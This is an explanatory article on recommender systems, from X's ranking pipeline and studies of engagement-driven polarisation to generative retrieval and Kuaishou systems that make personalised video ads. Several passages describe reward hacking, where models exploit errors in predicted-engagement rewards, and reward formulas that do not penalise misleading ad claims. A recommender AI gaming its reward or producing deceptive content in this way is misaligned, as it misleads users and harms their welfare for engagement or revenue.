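# Recommender systems that generate the content they recommend, and their side effects

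## What could a recommender do when it could only rank existing items?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a very large number and puts them in order. An item is anything a feed can show, such as a post, a video, an article or an advertisement. Recommender systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). For most of their history, they have only selected and ordered items that already existed. A system that does only this is a ranking-only recommender. A newer kind also makes items, such as a headline, an advertisement or a short video, for the user who is about to see them, and its builders can train it on how people respond. Judging what that changes requires understanding ranking-only recommenders first.

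### One feed request, step by step

The recommender chooses from a catalogue, the set of existing items available to it at a given moment. When a user opens the app, the recommender has to turn this catalogue into a short ordered list before the user loses patience.

X's recommender is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. It first did so in 2023, made a large update in 2025, and released a new version on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the notes to that version, X (2026) explains that when a user requests the "For You" feed, the system first fetches the list of accounts they follow and their recent engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and purchases.

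Scoring every post on the platform for every request would take too much computation, so the next step, candidate selection, narrows the field with a less demanding procedure. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from a similarity search over the rest of the platform. One neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of the code in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and found that this stage gathers about 1,700 posts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts that are too old (more than 48 hours in the 2025 code).

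The survivors go to a scoring model. For each post it predicts the probability of fifteen things the user might do, among them liking it, replying, reposting, watching the video, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns the fifteen predictions into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The system lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, then sorts the posts and keeps the top of the list. A final check removes spam and gore.

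The weights matter a great deal, but outsiders do not know them. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights in X's 2025 code, all with a default of zero because X sets the real values elsewhere. A 2023 document gives an idea of the proportions, with a reply weighted 27 times as heavily as a like.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) shows the effect of such weights with a made-up formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. A like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with a further term for time spent on the post. Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and no chance of a share. Ignoring time spent, it scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. An angry political post with a 5% chance of a like, 10% of a comment and 3% of a share scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.65, so it ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. The formula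 also subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform maximises engagement alone, and the negative weights at X support this.

After sending the feed, the system stores a record of the request, and the app records what the user does next. (X's code labels the storing stage "Side Effects", a programmer's term for caching and logging that is unrelated to the side effects discussed below.) Engineers use such records to train later versions of the scoring model, so users' replies affect its later predictions. X relies on these records more than most. The company writes that it has removed every hand-made rule about what makes a post relevant and instead uses a model that learns from sequences of engagement.

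### How much a ranking-only recommender can do

The action space of a system is the set of everything it is able to do. For a recommender, that means every item or sequence of items it could show. If the catalogue is C and the feed has room for k items, the action space of a ranking-only recommender is the set of ordered lists that it can draw from C:

A(C) = { (i₁, i₂, …, iₖ) : every item is in C, and no item appears twice }

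With n items in the catalogue, there are n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) such lists. A catalogue of 1,000 items gives about 9.6 × 10²⁹ ten-item lists. A computer writing out a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years. So a recommender that can only rank existing items still has an enormous amount of choice, and there is no reason to expect a system with that much choice to be harmless.

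However, all of those lists are drawn from the same thousand items, which limits what any ordering can achieve. Keeping the ten best-scoring posts maximises the sum of ten scores, but that sum cannot exceed ten times the score of the best post in C. If no post in the catalogue would keep a certain user up until three in the morning, reordering the posts is unlikely to do so.

The catalogue C contained only items that someone had judged worth the trouble and risk of making. A documentary costs money and a decent article takes a day, so people make them for audiences, and an item that would appeal to exactly one person mostly went unmade. Other items were missing because the people who wanted them could not pay for them. Still others would have found viewers, but no one dared to put their name to them, for fear of a lawsuit or of how their colleagues would react.

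Recommenders ranked existing items because, for most of their history, software could not produce a passable video or article for each user on demand. Nobody designed this limit as a safety measure, and it did not keep the catalogue clean, since people have always been willing to make and publish hateful or fraudulent things, and creators learn what the algorithm rewards. The limit only meant that a system, however strongly it optimized for a high score, could not recommend anything that scored higher than the best item someone had already made.

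### What the score leaves out

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what people value. X's weighted sum is one example. Platforms use proxies because they can count replies but cannot measure whether reading was worth the reader's time.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition or achievement, and had a language model label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking amplified among these posts correlated negatively with the user's own, at −0.15. Replies may explain this. People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they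 replied more indiscriminately, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against their values. A formula that counts a reply as a strong sign of interest will then show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say they have not tested this explanation causally. In their replication, the mismatch held for Democrats, while Republicans showed a slight match.

A side effect here is a change in users or the world, good or bad, that the system causes but its objective does not count. The fifteen predictions at X include blocking and reporting, so the score accounts for an annoyed user blocking an author. They don't include how the reader feels afterwards about people who vote for the other party, or whether the reader comes to want different things (a preference shift). If the feed changes either of these, that is a side effect, and the system will promote or prevent it only by accident.

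### Does ranking alone have side effects?

Researchers struggled for years to determine what a recommender could do by ranking alone, because a feed depends on the user's own choices as well as the algorithm. For example, someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the algorithm ranks them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, held those choices fixed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each participant. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the participant followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed,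 how it made them feel, whether it attacked a political group, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The engagement ranking showed readers angrier tweets than the chronological list did. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher overall and 0.75 higher among political tweets, where a standard deviation is the usual spread of ratings within the chronological list. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 higher. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and a little better about their own side, by 0.08.

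Across all subjects, users wanted the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking very slightly more than those in the chronological list (0.06), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets the proxy rose even though users wanted what they were shown less.

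The obvious fix is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets according to that person's answers. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so this ranking, though based on a better proxy, may make feeds more one-sided. With so few tweets per person, the simulation can't show what would happen on a real platform.

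The audit also recorded only how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and such feelings may fade. Milli and colleagues point to a large 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on how people felt about the other party over a period of up to three months.

Researchers can test whether the order of a feed changes people beyond the moment of reading by changing the order and waiting. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which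 checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as polarising.

The experiment ran for ten days per person in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group and showed another group extra ones higher up. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. All the posts already existed, and the extra ones came from other participants' feeds, so a recommender that could only rank existing items could have made the same changes.

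Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of the long-run change in how American partisans feel about each other. Both effects are statistically significant but imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, so either could be close to zero. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger also moved by about five points out of a hundred in the expected directions, and sadness by about four. These differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of the participants had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

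The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics, so the numbers may not hold for users who see little politics. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues therefore show that the order of existing posts can change how people feel about their political opponents, but the evidence that ranking for engagement favours hostile posts comes from the audit by Milli and colleagues.

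Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports similar results from a two-month field study covering about 20 million posts. The study compared three feeds: one ranked for engagement, modelled on those of X and Meta; one in chronological order; and one that held back the most prolific posters and probably toxic posts. People who used the third saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much.

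### An early alignment problem, or a problem of incentives?

Well before these experiments, some people had begun to see recommenders as a small-scale version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out where effort does the most good), that recommenders were already an example of this problem. They wrote that thousands of engineers and much of the world's computing power were devoted to increasing metrics such as clicks and time spent, which are only weakly related to what users care about. They expected several of the technical difficulties, such as learning from scarce human feedback and resisting manipulation, to recur with far more capable AI. With recommenders, they argued, researchers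 could test solutions on billions of people and quickly find out whether they worked.

They also tried to estimate the stakes. Users spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years a year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million years of healthy life a year. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Two years later, after a commenter had gone through their sources, a note on the essay acknowledged that the evidence of concrete harm was weak and speculative. Experiments since then have strengthened the evidence, though the effects they found are modest.

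The sharpest objection in the comments was that this is not a research problem. The commenter argued that the algorithms already maximise engagement, as their makers intend, and that the obstacles are politics and coordination. Another commenter suspected that the main obstacle was the difference between the interests of those who run such systems and those who use them. On this view, platforms would not use a better measure of what users value, because a platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. Vendrov and Nixon replied in the same thread that if companies had a robust, well-tested measure of value to the user, most would start to optimise for it even at some short-term cost. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender was unsure what such a measure would be, and added that Netflix, which sells subscriptions, has less reason than an advertising business to keep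 people watching.

The later experiments provide some evidence on this dispute but don't settle it. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when polarising posts moved down the feed, which suggests that a platform could make this change with little loss of engagement. But an experiment with 1,256 people cannot detect a small loss, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could detect and might care about.

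## Does generative retrieval create anything new?

By itself, generative retrieval creates nothing new. A model writes a short code, and a computer looks it up in a table of items that people have already made. The term "generative recommendation" causes confusion because researchers use it both for this and for item generation, which means producing a new item, or a new version of one, to show in a feed. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any recommender that uses a generative model at some stage, whether the model picks existing items or creates "virtual" ones. So a company that announces a generative recommender may have changed only how it searches its catalogue.

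The codes are worth understanding all the same, because they can also describe items that nobody has made.

### How a model finds an item by writing its code

The code, called a semantic ID, is a short sequence of numbers that describes an item's content, so similar items have similar codes. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) introduced semantic IDs to recommenders with TIGER, a system they tested on Amazon products.

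A neural network first turns a description of the item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. TIGER turned each product's title, price, brand and category into 768 numbers, which a second network compressed to 32.

The next step is quantisation, which replaces the embedding with the nearest entry from a fixed list, or codebook. A single codebook would give only a rough match, so the system works in layers. It finds the nearest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it from the embedding, and then matches the remainder against a second codebook, and so on. Suppose a video about baking sourdough has the embedding (6.2, 3.1). Real embeddings are much longer, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic:

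| Layer | To be matched | Nearest entry | Position in codebook | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.2, 3.1) | (6.0, 4.0) | 5 | (0.2, −0.9) |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.9) | (0.0, −1.0) | 2 | (0.2, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 7 | (−0.1, 0.0) |

The video's semantic ID is (5, 2, 7). The three entries add up to (6.3, 3.1), which is close to the original embedding. The first number gives the rough location and the later ones refine it, so a video about rye bread might have the code (5, 2, 3) and one about pizza ovens (5, 6, 1). Rajput and colleagues found that among Amazon's beauty products, most of the hair products shared the same first number. If two products had the same code, TIGER added another number to tell them apart.

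Once every item has a code, a person's history becomes a sequence of numbers, and engineers can train a model to continue it, much as a language model continues a text. For someone who has watched the rye bread video and then the pizza oven video, the model reads 5, 2, 3, 5, 6, 1 and computes a probability for every possible next number. Having written a 5, it computes probabilities for the number after that. The probability of the whole code is the product of the steps:

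P(5, 2, 7 | history) = P(5 | history) · P(2 | 5, history) · P(7 | 5, 2, history)

The model usually produces a list of candidates by keeping several promising partial codes at each step, a procedure called beam search. The recommender then looks up (5, 2, 7) in its table and finds the sourdough video, which existed before the user opened the app.

TIGER worked better than earlier methods. For beauty products, its top five suggestions included the product a person turned to next 4.5% of the time, against 3.9% for the best alternatives. With random codes in place of semantic ones, the figure fell to 3.0%, so the model uses the similarity between codes.

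Systems can use semantic IDs without generative retrieval. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also used them in ordinary ranking models to describe each item.

### Codes that match no item

The model can also generate a code that no video has. If (5, 2, 4) is such a code, the table has no entry for it and the recommender has nothing to show.

TIGER's codes had four numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The catalogues in its tests held only 10,000 to 20,000 products, but only 0.1% to 1.6% of its top-ten predictions were invalid. Rajput and colleagues suggested generating extra candidates and discarding the invalid ones, or showing an existing item whose code begins with the same numbers. In a later test, reported in *SIDScope* (2026), a TIGER-type model produced 988 invalid codes out of 25,000, or about 4%.

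The standard remedy is to stop the model from writing invalid codes. Engineers store all the valid codes in a trie, a tree in which each branch is a number and each complete path is the code of an existing item. Suppose that after 5, 2 the only branches are 3 and 7. The program sets the model's score for every other number to negative infinity, which makes its probability zero, and leaves the scores of 3 and 7 unchanged. The model cannot write (5, 2, 4), even if 4 originally had the highest score. *Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention* (2026) describes this procedure. In the *SIDScope* test, the restriction removed all the invalid codes, and the model found 39 of the 500 target items, up from 35.

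Systems vary widely in how much they depend on the trie. Fang, Liu and Saliba (2026), in *LEGIT*, describe a search engine they are building for the food delivery service Uber Eats. One model writes a whole page of stores and menu items as five-number codes. Only about one in ten billion well-formed codes corresponds to a real store or item. When they removed the trie and its accompanying checks, the model still wrote tidy pages with all twenty store slots filled, but none of the stores existed.

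Those checks also keep the catalogue up to date. For each request, they exclude stores that don't deliver to the user's address and, as the page fills, stores already on it. With everything in place, each page passed a separate check that its entries existed, were available to the user and appeared only once.

A restricted model of this kind can therefore only produce lists of items from the catalogue C, and those lists are all already in A(C), the action space of a ranking-only recommender. An unrestricted model can generate additional codes, but they don't correspond to any items.

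### What generative retrieval changes without new items

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, has tested generative retrieval on a large scale. Its older recommender worked in stages, as X's does, so the ranking model could not recommend a good video that an earlier stage had left out.

In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the stages with one model that generates the codes of several videos in a row. They first trained it on successful sessions, judged by criteria such as long watch time, or likes and shares. They also trained a reward model to predict how well a list of videos will score on watch time, views, follows and likes. For a small sample of the training data, OneRec generated 128 candidate lists per user. They then trained it to make the list with the highest predicted reward more likely and the list with the lowest less likely.

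In a live comparison on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, OneRec raised total watch time by 1.68% and average time per video by 6.56%. Without the reward-model step, which trains OneRec on predicted engagement, the gains were 1.21% and 5.01%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that step. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that OneRec was weaker on interactions such as likes.

A reward model only predicts what users will do, and a system trained on it can learn to exploit its errors, which is called reward hacking. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives this as one reason for training OneRec-V2 on what users actually did. A video counted as a success if the user watched it for unusually long compared with videos of similar length in their history, and as a failure if they pressed "dislike". In a one-week test, users spent 0.467% more time in Kuaishou and 0.741% more in its sister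 app, Kuaishou Lite, with OneRec-V2 than with the first version.

Changing the reward used to train OneRec-V2 substantially changed what people did, even though the system only selected existing videos. In a separate experiment on Kuaishou, a version trained with the reward model raised comments by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%. A version trained on actual feedback, mostly watch time, raised comments by 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%.

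When OneRec-V2 handled all requests from a test group, views of "cold-start" videos, those with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The system's objective did not account for this drop. If newcomers get fewer viewers, some may stop uploading, which would eventually change the catalogue, but the experiment did not measure this.

The drop is surprising, because semantic IDs should help new items. A new video can have a code based on its content before anyone has watched it, and in Rajput and colleagues' tests, TIGER recommended unseen products better than a simple similarity search did. But a model can still be biased towards codes that appeared often in its training data. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) notes that generative retrieval models perform poorly on new items, and reports that restricting the model to a set of new items improves its results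 on them considerably.

Kuaishou's advertising model had a better result for smaller advertisers. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* that it increased delivery of ads from small and medium-sized advertisers by 17.5%. They attribute gains of this kind partly to content-based codes and partly to an index that can add a new ad within seconds.

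The advertising model's main objective was revenue. After writing an ad's code, it predicts the ad's expected revenue, which the company uses to rank the candidates. Training gives extra weight to users with a high advertising value, and to purchases over clicks. In live tests, the model increased advertising revenue by up to 4.2% over the older system. OneRec-V2's gain on the same task was 1.68%, and changes to the training accounted for most of the difference. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a successor that added another 3.07%.

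None of these gains required new items. They came from better use of the existing catalogue, which generative retrieval makes possible in two ways. First, a single model can reach any item in the catalogue without a separate stage to choose a few thousand to score, although it does not examine every item because beam search drops most partial codes early. Second, engineers can train the whole system on the result they want, such as watch time or revenue, whereas they previously had to train each stage separately. A recommendation still cannot be better than the best item in the catalogue, but the recommender is more likely to find that item.

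### What an unused code could describe

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe another Kuaishou system, whose codes for a video's content have four layers with 8,192 possible values each. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, the number of possible codes is

8,192⁴ = (2¹³)⁴ = 2⁵² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵

or about 4.5 quadrillion. A catalogue of a billion videos, each with its own code, would use one in every 4.5 million.

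Kuaishou's advertising model has a smaller set of about 69 billion possible codes, and its ads use only 0.034% of them. Xue and colleagues still report a collision rate of 18%, where a collision means that different ads share a code. The ads evidently cluster in a few regions of the set.

An unused code still stands for a definite point in the embedding space, which anyone with the codebooks can find by adding up the code's entries. If entry 4 in the third codebook of the baking example is (−0.4, 0.3), the code (5, 2, 4) stands for the point (5.6, 3.3), near the sourdough video. That point might correspond to a video about baking bread over a campfire, which nobody in this example has filmed.

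Some combinations probably don't describe a sensible item. The third codebook is the same whatever the first two numbers are, so an entry that separates one kind of bread from another may mean little when it follows the code for hair products. A model's prediction of an unused code also doesn't prove that the user wants such an item. The model learned from the codes of existing items, and the prediction may be a mistake.

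Restricted decoding discards the code in either case, so nobody finds out whether the user would have watched the video. A company that can make videos on demand could instead use the code as a specification for a new video. Cheng and colleagues' system does this for advertisements, and queues a code for production when no stored video matches it.

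## How does a recommender generate an item for a particular user?

Kuaishou's advertising system infers a user's interests and makes a matching video without a request from the user. Most item generation is more limited. A system can rewrite how an existing item appears in the feed, host items that users ask for, or make new items without a request. These three degrees of generation differ in how much of the item is new and who decides to make it.

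### Three degrees of item generation

The smallest change a recommender can make to an item is to its presentation, such as its headline, thumbnail or ad text. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites the titles of search ads on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. One language model condenses the ads a user has clicked into an embedding. Another takes this embedding, the original title and the product's selling points, and writes a title that stresses the points this user is likely to care about, or adds a phrase such as "a must-have for office workers". Writing a separate title for every pair of user and ad would take too much computation, so the system groups users with similar interests and writes titles only for the groups that best match each ad. In a live test, the new titles led to a 0.476% increase in Adss, an advertising metric used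 by Douyin's owner, ByteDance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a title with invented claims may suit a user even better, and they filter out such titles.

A recommender can also tailor a video's thumbnail to each viewer. The system in Zhao, He and colleagues' *What Would You Click?* (2026) finds the frames most likely to interest a given viewer. An image editor then reworks the best frame, lightly or heavily depending on which thumbnails the viewer has clicked before. In a study with 30 people, one of these thumbnails was the first choice 63.3% of the time, and no competing method reached more than 8.3%. The comparison favors the system, because each set of options included five of its thumbnails, edited to different degrees, and six alternatives. People choosing at random would have picked one of the system's thumbnails 45% of the time. For shops, *Personalized Image Generation with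 Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) tests models that place a product in a scene chosen to suit a customer's past reviews.

If a recommender has m versions of every item and the feed has k slots, it can choose from mᵏ times as many lists as it could with one version of each. With five headlines per item and ten slots, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as many lists. The articles, videos and products behind the headlines stay the same, so a new headline can get more clicks for a dull article without making the article any better.

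A platform can also host items that users ask for. Someone types a description, a model generates the video, and the platform adds it to the catalogue, where the recommender can show it to other people. Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, had made 200 million videos on request by July 2025, about a year after its launch, according to China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). *TasteRoute* (2026) describes a program that can personalise this process by predicting, before any video exists, which of several video generators will produce the result that a particular user prefers.

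The recommender now draws its lists from C ∪ P, where C is the catalogue and P is the set of prompted items. P can contain videos that no film crew would have thought worth making, because a user only needs to describe an idea in a sentence or two. But the recommender still depends on people's ideas, because a video outside the catalogue doesn't exist until someone asks for it.

A system that makes items on its own initiative removes this dependence. It infers an interest from what the user has watched, clicked or bought, and generates something to match. Its lists can then come from C ∪ G, where G is everything the generator can produce. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, a proposal for personalised video advertising, express the difference as two maximisation problems. Let U(v) be the value to the advertiser of showing video v to a certain user, for a given product and in a given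 setting. A system that selects from finished ads looks for

max U(v) over all v in C

while a system that generates them looks for

max U(v) over all v in V

where V contains every video that anyone could make. Since V includes all of C, the second maximum is at least as high as the first. How much of the difference a real system can capture depends on the quality of its generator, and on how well it can estimate U for a video that nobody has watched. In advertising, the product also stays fixed. The system can invent a new story about a coffee machine, but it cannot invent the coffee machine.

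### From GeneRec to images without prompts

In *Generative Recommendation* (2023), written when video generators were still poor, Wang, Lin and colleagues proposed GeneRec, a recommender that would edit and create items as well as select them. Their reasons were that existing items may not meet a person's wishes, for example for a music video by a particular singer in a particular style, and that people can tell a system what they want faster in words than through clicks.

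GeneRec has three modules. An "instructor" reads the user's requests and past clicks and decides whether to generate anything. An "AI editor" adapts an existing item, for instance by changing a short video's style or cutting it into clips on different themes for different people. An "AI creator" makes a new item. The edited or new item can join the catalogue and compete with items made by people, or it can go straight to the user if they have clearly asked for generated items or repeatedly rejected human-made ones.

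Wang and colleagues proposed that GeneRec check every generated item for bias, privacy, safety, authenticity and legal compliance before anyone sees it, and add a digital watermark to identify it as AI-made. The authenticity check would compare facts and statistics in the item with reliable sources. The privacy check is needed because an item generated from one user's data may reveal something about that user when other people see it, a risk that is smaller for recommenders that only rank existing items. Wang and colleagues also suggested that a platform might delete generated items once the user has seen them. GeneRec was mainly a plan, though in their experiments with short videos, the tools of the time could do some of the editing and creation tasks.

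GeneRec relied heavily on instructions, which people are often unwilling to give. In *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore built REBECA, which generates images from a user's past ratings alone, without a text prompt. They trained it on 40,988 Flickr photographs that 210 paid raters had scored from 1 to 5. They counted a 4 or 5 as a like and left out raters with fewer than 100 likes.

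REBECA first generates an embedding and then turns it into an image. In terms of probability, this is approximately

P(image | user, rating) ≈ P(embedding | user, rating) · P(image | embedding)

The embedding comes from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. The model was trained on the photographs' embeddings with random noise added, and it learned to predict this noise from the noisy embedding, the rater's identity and the rating. To generate a new embedding, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, as if the embedding belonged to a photograph that this user had liked. The finished embedding describes a new image, which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, then draws.

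One setting, ω, determines how strongly the user's taste affects the result. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the user and rating (ε_user) and once without them (ε_general), and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_general + (1 + ω) · (ε_user − ε_general)

A higher ω produces images that suit the user's taste more closely but vary less. In the tests, predicted liking rose until ω reached about 10 and then levelled off.

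The researchers could not ask the original raters about the images, so they trained a second model on the ratings to predict whether a given person would like a given image. They generated 30 images for each rater. Predicted liking was almost six standard deviations higher when the images were assigned to the correct raters than when they were shuffled randomly among them. REBECA therefore tailors its images to individuals, at least by the standard of a model trained on the same people's ratings, but it is unknown whether the raters would have liked them.

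Later research extends this approach to other kinds of content. *TailorMind* (2026) builds profiles from users' behaviour histories and generates content from them, but notes that these histories are often too sparse and noisy to be reliable. A generated image of a physical product is only a design. Hou and colleagues mention a system that generates outfits for individual users, which clothing makers could use to help decide what to produce.

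### How Kuaishou turns a prediction into a video

Recommendation-as-Generation, which Cheng and colleagues published in June 2026, is a complete system of this kind, and Kuaishou has deployed it for advertising.

In this system, every video has two semantic IDs: a content code for its subjects and topics, and a style code for its look, rhythm and atmosphere. To produce these codes, one model describes the video's content and style separately, and another turns each description, together with the video's images, into an embedding. Training discourages the two embeddings from overlapping, so two nappy advertisements, one a comedy and the other a calm demonstration, should have similar content codes but different style codes. Each code has four numbers, which gives 2¹⁰⁴ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10³¹.

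When a user opens the app, a recommendation model predicts all eight numbers. It uses the user's age, gender, region and device type, and what they have watched, clicked and bought. Up to this point the system works like generative retrieval, except that it also predicts a style.

The codes determine what kind of video to make. A language model called the Instruction Model then translates them into a shot-by-shot script, which specifies the contents of each scene, the camera movements and the pace. It learned to do this from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos. For an advertisement, it also receives information about the product and the marketing topics, which determines what the video should sell.

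Three video agents, which are the same language model with different instructions and tools, turn the script into a video. The visual agent divides the video into scenes, decides their layout and length, and can use Kuaishou's video generators. The audio agent adds speech and music that fit the scenes. The effects agent adds subtitles, transitions and a "call to action", such as a prompt to buy. The agents can then revise the video, but only twice, to limit the time and cost.

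Cheng and colleagues give the example of a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in life as a young mother, baby care, household goods and good value. The recommendation model turns these interests into codes, and the other parts of the system produce a video ad to match.

### What the reward counts

Engineers train the system with reinforcement learning. It produces several candidates, a formula gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes candidates like those with above-average rewards more likely in future. For a candidate y, the reward is

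R(y) = R_feedback(y) − λₐ · max(0, τₐ − R_align(y)) − λ_q · max(0, τ_q − R_quality(y))

where

R_feedback(y) = R_real(y) + R_pred(y)

R_feedback is the primary objective. R_real represents what users did when they saw the video, such as clicking, liking, saving or buying. These responses are rare and often arrive late, so the engineers fill the gaps with R_pred, the engagement that Kuaishou's existing ranking models predict. This brings back the risk of reward hacking, because a video can score well when a ranking model is wrong about it.

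The other two terms are penalties. R_align measures how well the script and the finished video match the predicted codes. R_quality combines scores for the picture, for how well the sound fits it, and for the subtitles and effects. The minimum is τₐ for R_align and τ_q for R_quality. If a candidate falls below a minimum, the formula subtracts the shortfall multiplied by λₐ or λ_q, respectively. Otherwise, max(0, …) is zero and there is no penalty. The multipliers change during training, depending on how far candidates fall short.

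Suppose that τₐ is 0.8, τ_q is 0.7 and both multipliers are 2. Three invented videos would then score as follows:

| Video | R_feedback | R_align | R_quality | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.78 |

Video A has the highest engagement but loses because it is too far from the predicted interest. Videos B and C both meet the minimums for matching that interest and for quality, so only their engagement matters. B has more engagement, so it gets a higher reward than C, even though C matches the interest better and is better made.

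For the video agents, each minimum is 1.1 standard deviations above the average score before reinforcement learning. The Instruction Model's minimum for alignment is slightly easier to meet, and the recommendation model's is much easier. Neither of these two models has a minimum for quality.

No term in the formula measures truthfulness or the user's welfare. R_align comes closest to measuring what the user wants, but it only compares the video with the system's own prediction. R_quality can reward a well-designed subtitle whether or not it is true. Kuaishou may check ads for false claims separately, but the reward does not distinguish an honest ad from a misleading one that gets the same response and meets the same minimums.

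Such a term is possible, and a newer Kuaishou system has one. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, train a model to write ad scripts for individual users with the reward

R = 0.3 · R_struct + 0.4 · R_pers + 0.3 · R_prod

R_struct checks the script's format and whether its scenes are coherent and physically plausible. For R_pers, a language model judges how well the script suits the user's profile, which records interests, preferred styles, "implicit needs" and whether the person tends to buy based on price, quality or trends. For R_prod, a language model judges whether the script shows the right product and brand, and whether its claims are accurate and not exaggerated.

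Accuracy is therefore one of several considerations, and a script can make up for inaccuracy by scoring higher on another. If an exaggerated claim lowers R_prod by 0.2, the total falls by 0.06, and a rise of 0.15 in R_pers restores it. The formula does not include engagement, which affects MAPS later, when another agent examines how the user responded to an ad and revises the profile or the script before the next ad.

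### Why the video is not ready when the user arrives

Kuaishou's system takes about 100 milliseconds to predict a user's codes, about 2.5 seconds to write the script, and about 180 seconds to make the video with its video agents. That is too long for a user to wait for an advertisement, so Kuaishou generates videos in advance and stores them in a cache that the system can search by code.

If the cache contains a video with the predicted content and style, the user sees it at once. If the cache has the right content only in another style, the user sees that version, and the system schedules the missing version for production, with popular styles first. If the cache has nothing with the right content, the user sees the video whose code is most similar to the predicted one, and the system adds the missing code to the production queue with priority.

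During a request, the system can therefore only choose among videos that already exist. Its action space at that moment is A(C), just as it is for a ranking-only recommender. But the catalogue itself keeps growing:

C(later) = C(now) ∪ {videos finished in the meantime}

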